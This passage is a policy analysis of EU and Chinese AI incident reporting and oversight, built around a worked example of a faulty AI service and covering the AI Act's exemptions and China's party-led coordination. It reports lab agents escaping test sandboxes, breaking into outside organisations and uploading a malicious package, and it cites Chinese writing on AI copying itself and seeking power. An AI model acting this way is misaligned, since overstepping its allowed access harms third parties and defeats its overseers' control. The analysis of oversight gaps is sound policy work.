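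An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that disconnects an overloaded power line to prevent a fire still counts, while software that only improves efficiency has no safety function under the new definition. But the definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, so a grid company and its regulator could easily disagree about whether it includes a program that forecasts demand.

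### A worked example

Suppose a software company builds a new AI service on another developer's frontier model and starts selling it in the EU in mid-December 2027. Three banks use the service to decide on personal loans and to check payments for fraud. A power company uses it to disconnect lines that are about to overload.

At 9:00 on Monday 10 January 2028, a faulty update makes the service misread numbers. The banks' systems block legitimate payments and refuse loans to people who should get them. The power company's system disconnects healthy lines, cutting electricity to 40,000 homes for three hours. No attacker is involved, and everyone notices the problem immediately.

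The banks report under DORA. An incident is major if it affects critical services and passes at least two of several thresholds, such as more than two hours of downtime or disruption to more than 10% of the service's customers. A bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it. If all three banks classify the failure as major at 11:30, their first reports are due at 15:30.

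The power company reports under NIS2, which allows 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. If its government has identified it as a critical entity, the company might also have to report under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. That directive doesn't cover matters that fall under NIS2, including cybersecurity, so a second report is likely only if the failure had physical effects that the authorities treat separately, such as a damaged substation.

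| Who reports | Law | To whom | First report due | Later reports due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank | DORA | National financial supervisor | Monday 15:30 | Thursday 15:30, and a final report a month later |
| Power company | NIS2 | National cyber incident team or regulator | Tuesday 9:00 | Thursday 9:00, and a final report a month later |
| Power company, if the directive applies | Critical Entities Resilience Directive | National authority for critical entities | Tuesday 9:00 | Detailed report within another month, where relevant |
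| Software company, if the incident is "serious" | AI Act | National authority for that use of AI | 12, 20 or 25 January, depending on the harm | Full report, if the first was incomplete |
| Developer of the frontier model, if the incident is "serious" | AI Act | AI Office, part of the Commission | "Without undue delay" | As needed |

The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives the software company up to 15 days to report a serious incident after the company, or in some cases its customer, becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days if somebody died and two if critical infrastructure suffered "serious and irreversible" disruption. The report is due sooner if the company has already established that its AI probably caused the harm.

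The power cut probably doesn't meet the two-day test, because the company restored supply within three hours. If a patient who relied on an electric breathing machine died during the cut, the ten-day limit would apply. The refused loans count as a serious incident only if they broke laws that protect fundamental rights, for example by discriminating against an ethnic group. The blocked payments don't count, because AI that detects fraud isn't high-risk. So the AI Act might not require anyone to report a failure that affected three banks and 40,000 homes in one morning.

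### Duplicate reports and gaps

The three banks and the power company would file at least 12 reports between them under DORA and NIS2. Each bank would describe the same faulty update, probably without knowing that the others had the same problem. If customers' personal data leaked, each would also have 72 hours to notify a data protection authority.

To reduce duplicate reporting, the AI Act requires the supplier of a listed high-risk system to report only violations of fundamental rights if it already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. The Commission's draft guidance treats NIS2 as equivalent for critical infrastructure, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. This spares companies paperwork, but an AI authority may not hear about a power cut that AI caused.

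The exception depends on the supplier's own duties. The software company in the example may have none under NIS2, which covers cloud providers and certain other types of business but not every AI company. The company could then owe a full report under the AI Act while its customer reported the same power cut under NIS2. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the draft guidance also leaves out frontier developers' separate duty to report to the AI Office.

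The word "irreversible" creates the largest gap. A model that caused a short power cut in a different city every week might never trigger the two-day deadline, even though the pattern would be an obvious warning. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft guidance defines a disruption as "serious" if it results in an imminent threat. That clarifies "serious", but a grid failure can be extremely dangerous and still be reversible.

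NIS2 and DORA are better at catching outages than bad decisions. When a payment system stops, staff know they have an incident. If a credit model becomes 5% more likely to refuse good borrowers, the computers keep running, and a bank may take months to notice.

The national cyber incident team is the most likely to connect the reports in the example. Financial supervisors have to pass details of major incidents to the authorities under NIS2, so this team could hear from both the banks and the power company. It would still need to spot the shared supplier. If the banks and the power company were in four different countries, the four national teams would have to compare reports.

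### The proposed single entry point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, run a single website for reporting incidents. A company would enter the facts once, and the site would send them to the right authorities. According to Conventus Law, ENISA would build the site on a platform it was already developing for reports about insecure products, and companies could retrieve their earlier submissions.

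The industry body DIGITALEUROPE liked the idea but wanted the site to cover more laws, including the AI Act (DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026)). In the example, the software company's report could then have gone to the same place as its customers' reports.

Several governments rejected a central site because they thought it would be complicated and might endanger national security and the security of information systems, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) records that Germany had worked out a joint position with France, Italy and the Netherlands. An early counter-proposal in the Council, where the governments negotiate, would have reduced ENISA's role to a public website explaining where to report.

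Under the position the governments agreed on 21 October 2026, each country would have its own entry point, and the EU would provide only an information point and rules to make reports more similar across borders. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

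The security worry is reasonable, and critics had the same one about Gold Eagle. National entry points would still help a power company that works in one country, but much less with a failure that crosses borders, unless the national systems exchange reports automatically. One compromise might be for each national system to send ENISA only the name of the failed product and the time of the failure. This would reveal little about any victim's defences, but ENISA could still see that four organisations had lost the same AI service at 9:00.

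### How the authorities are connected

The AI Act normally makes a country's financial supervisors responsible for enforcing its high-risk rules at banks. A supervisor that already checks whether a bank lends sensibly can therefore check its credit-scoring AI, and the bank doesn't have to explain its lending to a separate AI regulator. Supervisors must also tell the European Central Bank about anything they find that might matter to its own supervision of banks. But few financial supervisors have many AI specialists, and they know little about how a product from a bank's AI supplier behaves in a power station.

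The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment also put it in charge of many AI products built on a model made by the same developer or another company in its group. National authorities still supervise some of these products, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor. They can ask the AI Office to act on a product it supervises, but it has up to four months to say whether it will, which is very slow for a fault that is blocking payments.

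The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It can compare how countries apply the act and recommend a common approach, but it can't order a company to do anything or settle a dispute between a bank supervisor and an energy regulator.

The AI Office also has few people for the job. Before it gained its full powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). It can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Rules that took effect on 10 August set out how developers must give officials access to a model and how the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate it (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

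DORA deals with shared suppliers more directly. Every financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts and gives it to its supervisor. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets combine these registers to see which suppliers many firms depend on. America's financial stability council has no comparable list.

In November 2025 the three authorities used the registers to designate the first 19 critical suppliers:

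- Cloud and software: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP.
- Consulting and IT services: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services.
- Telecommunications and data centres: Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion (part of Digital Realty) and Orange.
- Financial data and software: Bloomberg, FIS and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business.

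Five of Britain's nine designated suppliers belong to groups on this list. As in Britain, none of the 19 is primarily an AI developer, but the authorities could add one if enough financial firms came to depend on it.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect sites and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide sales, for up to six months. For a company with sales of €100 billion a year, that is about €2.7 million a day. The supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. National supervisors can then make banks suspend or end their use of the service. This power is as hard to use as its British equivalent.

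Nobody oversees shared AI suppliers to power companies in the same way. In the example, financial authorities could find the software company in the banks' registers and, if they had designated it, question it. The power company's contract would not appear in those registers.

### Delaying the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules for credit and infrastructure were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which took effect six days earlier, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The delay effectively postpones the reports that suppliers of high-risk AI must make too, since their systems don't legally become high-risk until those dates. The amendment did not delay the duties for frontier models.

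Parliament and the Council cited delays in the technical standards that explain how to comply and in setting up many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. A small company selling credit-scoring software would have had to guess what counted as accurate enough, pay for tests, and perhaps pay again when the official standard appeared. Different countries might also have judged the same product differently.

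Digital-rights groups thought the EU's wider effort to simplify its digital laws went too far, while industry complained that it was too slow (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). The main problem with the 16-month delay is that banks and utilities won't wait to install AI. Some of the systems they buy in the meantime may escape the rules for years. If a supplier sells the first copy of a system before December 2027, it can keep selling that system afterwards without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

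The exemption could also discourage improvements. A supplier that redesigned a credit model to make it safer might have to meet every high-risk requirement, while a competitor that left its old model unchanged would remain exempt. Most products may not keep the exemption for long, because software usually changes often.

Postponing the detailed design rules was reasonable because companies can't follow standards that don't exist. The case for postponing incident reports is much weaker. A supplier doesn't need a technical standard to report that its product caused a death, and the AI Office could have collected the reports in countries whose authorities weren't ready. Those reports would also have shown the people writing the standards how AI fails in practice.

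### Agents that escaped from tests

The first hard test of the AI Act came from accidents at AI laboratories. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had attacked three outside organisations during tests. Its later review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covered four cases. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the models had internet access because of a setup mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide their actions.

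Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express, and government testers in Britain had a similar incident.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting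 on incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it.

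Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these tests. The act exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, according to the text published by activeMind.legal. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. If the escaped agents ran on unreleased models, the companies can argue that the Commission had no product to regulate yet.

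The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, in which a developer gathers data on how a system performs its intended job. An agent that escapes by accident and breaks into a real company is operating outside the laboratory, but its escape doesn't fit the rest of that definition well.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The act partly supports this argument. Under its preamble, developers should deal with systemic risks throughout a model's life, and they must notify the Commission when they know that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can be before release. The act also requires developers of the most capable models to try to make them misbehave in tests, which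 arguably implies a duty to run those tests carefully.

The Commission's case is strongest for models already on sale in the EU at the time of the test, because the exemption for work before release would no longer apply. For a model that nobody outside the company had used, the companies' reading of the text seems better. Much therefore depends on the dates and versions given in the replies, which officials are now studying.

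There is also a good reason for the exemption, because if every experiment risked a fine, companies might run fewer tests of dangerous abilities or keep quiet about accidents. But developers also switch off a model's safeguards during these tests, so it is risky to leave them outside the law.

Even if the act covers the tests, the companies may not have had to report the escapes as serious incidents, because the break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and did not permanently disable any infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice for frontier models, which both companies signed in 2025, more clearly covers the escapes. It calls for developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. If the act included that duty and applied it both before and after a model's release, companies would clearly have to report the next such escape, but they would not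 need approval for ordinary research.

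## China: AI security and economic development under party leadership

Like other governments, China divides responsibility for AI among several ministries, but the Communist Party ranks above all the ministries. Its leaders can settle disputes between industry and security officials without waiting for a court or a new law. Even so, in September 2026 the minister of state security publicly called for departments to coordinate better.

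### Planning development and security together

Chinese policy documents on AI regularly direct officials to plan development and security together. This idea is part of Xi Jinping's 2014 "overall national security concept", which treats the economy, technology and the party's hold on power as parts of national security. A country that relies on foreign chips and models is vulnerable because suppliers can cut it off, as the United States has done with its best chips, so building AI at home counts as a security measure. Security also protects growth, because a serious accident could discourage companies from using AI. US Treasury Secretary Bessent similarly counts growth as part of financial stability.

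In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised a "dynamic balance" and said AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. This gives officials little guidance when development and security conflict, for example when deciding whether to hold back a new model for two months of testing.

Security also has a broader meaning in China than in most of the American arrangements. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, described six kinds of AI risk in an article that September. The first was political rumours and harmful content, which he called a threat to "China's political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The second was cyberattacks. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos, which had also alarmed Washington, and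 OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to China's infrastructure.

### The party commissions and the ministries

Three party commissions set the direction:

- The *Central National Security Commission*, which Xi chairs, deals with security as a whole. In May 2023 it called for better governance of AI security.
- The *Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission*, which Xi also chairs, oversees internet and data policy. Its office doubles as the government's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* notes.
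- The *Central Science and Technology Commission* dates from a reorganisation in 2023, which made the science ministry its office.

Below them, the CAC leads on writing and enforcing AI rules, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*. The NDRC runs the programme for spreading AI through the economy and has considerable influence over computing and data. The industry ministry promotes industrial uses and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, supervises the protection of important computer systems.

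These titles and the signatures on joint rules are public, but the commissions publish little about their discussions, so outsiders have to infer who won an argument from which agency signs a document or takes over a task. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes a coordinating role that officials never announced and that apparently belongs to the NDRC. Sheehan says it is unclear how the coordination works or how effective it is.

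Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, dispute the common view that China has a comprehensive, top-down AI regime that leaves little room for anyone else to act.

### Which rules bind

| Instrument | Does it bind? |
|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure rules (2021) | Yes, for operators in important sectors |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Yes, but its article on AI mostly sets goals for the state |
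| Registration of public AI services | Yes, for services that could influence public opinion |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | No |
| National emergency plan (2025) | It directs officials rather than AI developers |

The 2021 rules cover sectors such as energy, water, transport, finance and telecommunications. The ministry in charge of each sector decides which operators must follow them. Those operators must test their security at least once a year, report serious incidents, and submit any purchases that could affect national security for review. These duties apply whether or not a system contains AI.

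The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst cases, such as a security failure that stops critical infrastructure from doing its main job. That is a small sum for a national grid company, but the responsible managers can also be fined up to 1 million yuan personally. The law's article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing power, improving ethical rules and monitoring risks more closely, but it doesn't specify what developers must test.

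Registration is the most direct control on AI models. Companies whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people must assess the security of those services and file their language models with the CAC, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A 2024 technical document for these assessments called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for the model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The questions mostly concern what a model writes, so a model that was very good at breaking into computers could still pass. The scheme does not cover models that don't serve the public, such as one used only by a power company's engineers.

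Framework 2.0, released in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, covers more extreme dangers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework describes AI making a sudden leap in intelligence, then acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. But the framework is voluntary, and China's strictest AI rules deal with what chatbots tell the public rather than with loss of control.

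The national emergency plan lists AI security among the risks officials should watch for. The listing could help a ministry get money and staff for monitoring, but such a plan does not set a threshold for when an AI company should switch off a model.

Two measures from 2026 go a little further. In April the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued rules on ethics reviews of AI projects, which rely mainly on organisations reviewing themselves, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. In May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry published guidelines on AI agents, under which developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. The guidelines are probably weaker than they sound, since Trivium China, a research firm, described them as high-level opinions that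 lay the groundwork for later regulation.

### AI Plus and the power grid

The government launched its AI Plus programme in August 2025 and wants use of AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A plan for the energy industry followed a few weeks later. The target is to have at least five specialised large models deeply integrated into the grid, power generation, coal, and oil and gas by 2027.

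A provincial grid company might consider an AI model that forecasts demand and suggests which lines to switch. If the model works, the company's managers can present it to the central government as a success. But the grid is critical infrastructure, so the company has to include the new system in its annual security tests and may have to submit the purchase for review. If the model caused a serious security incident, the company would have to report it.

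Chinese officials are promoting AI in major industries while warning about its reliability. The NDRC is setting up pilot bases for AI in energy, manufacturing, transport and medicine, according to 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案*. In September, Wang Lihong, a CAC official, warned that tiny changes in the input can make a model give a wrong answer and that the cause is hard to trace. Wang said such flaws seriously restrict large-scale use where safety requirements are high and there is little room for error, according to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). That concern applies to power grids, and energy is one of the NDRC's pilot sectors.

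A company could reconcile the two by letting the model make suggestions and having human operators decide, as the May guidelines recommend for agents. But if the model made 200 suggestions in a shift and an operator spent two minutes checking each, the checks would take almost seven hours. The operator would soon approve most suggestions without checking them, or the company would have to hire more people, which would defeat part of the purpose of using the model.

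The adoption target has a number and a date, but the general security rules set no reliability standard for grid models, so a danger is easier to overlook than a missed target. It may help that the National Energy Administration, which the NDRC oversees, is responsible for both AI adoption and cybersecurity in the power industry. It can weigh both aims without a dispute between ministries, but it also has to judge the safety of projects it has promoted.

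The case for speed is much stronger for some other kinds of work. The NDRC wants to start with dangerous, dirty and exhausting jobs, such as mining and emergency rescue. Even an imperfect machine can save lives if it replaces a person in a coal mine.

### The November announcement on legislation

At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. It would also make laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang also set out the next steps for AI Plus.

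Standards for the whole life cycle of AI models, including those that never serve the public, could close some of the gaps above by covering training data, tests before release, monitoring in use and the replacement of old models. Their effect would depend largely on whether they are compulsory. China already has nearly 200 key AI standards, according to the industry ministry (Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026)), but many Chinese technical standards are only recommendations.

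*中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the business news site Caixin (财新网), reports that China still has no national law devoted to AI. The cabinet put a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. Chinese scholars have written their own drafts, but these have no legal effect. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the current system as a collection of separate measures for particular technologies.

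### The Qiushi essay on loss of control

On 16 November the party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay said frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. It also said that criminals had used AI in 2026 to attack water and power systems in several cities around the world.

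According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The essay calls on governments to set firm safety limits while leaving industry room to experiment. It does not propose slowing AI down, and it opposes stretching the idea of national security to justify restrictions on AI.

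The warning had precedents. The CAC described a possible loss of control in its first framework in 2024, Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and Wang Lihong had cited the recent cases of AI agents breaking out of test environments. So the essay is good evidence that senior people in the party system take the danger seriously, but it does little to show that they will restrict Chinese developers. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the kind of development the essay warns about.

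Three days after the essay appeared, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short account of the meeting gave little more detail.

### Whether party leadership solves coordination

China can act quickly once its leaders care about something. The ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a security review of its data, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Seven agencies, including the police, the state security ministry and the transport and tax authorities, then jointly sent staff to the company. Didi had no realistic way to resist, and a year later the CAC fined it about $1.2 billion.

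China can also make rules quickly. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI services offered to the public in April 2023, and the final version was in force by mid-August. The EU proposed its AI Act more than three years before the first duties under it applied.

But coordination also failed in the Didi case. The CAC had reportedly urged the company to postpone its share sale, but no agency stopped the sale, and officials later punished the company over a matter they could have settled before it went ahead.

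Ministries also remain rivals. It took ten agencies to issue the ethics rules, and the AI law has stalled despite years of official interest. Xi and a few colleagues can settle disputes between ministries, but they have time for only a small number. The rest go back to officials who, as in other countries, want to protect their own programmes.

Local governments have their own reasons to move fast. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation, in which both central and local authorities promoted AI. A city that builds a data centre gets construction work and a project to show Beijing within a year or two, but if too many cities do the same, other places may bear much of the cost. The NDRC has warned against a rush to build the national computing network, which could attract 4 trillion yuan of new investment by 2030, according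 to now財經's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. The warning suggests that local governments do not simply follow the central plan.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell how well the system handles software flaws. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. This gives the state much better information than Gold Eagle, which depends on voluntary reporting. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule was also helping Chinese state hackers, because they had begun to use more flaws that nobody else knew about. That link is inferred from the timing, but it is plausible because the NSA is also tempted to use such flaws for hacking. American companies, however, can refuse to report flaws to the government.

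Outside review of AI is weak in China. Chinese standards let developers hire other organisations to assess safety, and expect outside researchers to test open models, but China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment belonging to the British AI Security Institute. China's practice of releasing models openly helped there, because foreigners can examine an open model without Beijing's consent, though they can't examine the model in use in a provincial control room.

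The biggest problem is getting bad news to national leaders. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system for hospitals to report dangerous infections directly to Beijing. In Wuhan at the end of 2019, the system did not work as intended, and police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new disease. On 23 January 2020 the authorities closed off the city of 11 million people within hours, but they had already lost several weeks.

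An engineer who finds a fault in a power company's showcase AI model could face similar pressure to keep quiet. Chen has proposed a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings. It would be far more useful if engineers could report to it directly, without going through managers who have to meet an adoption target.
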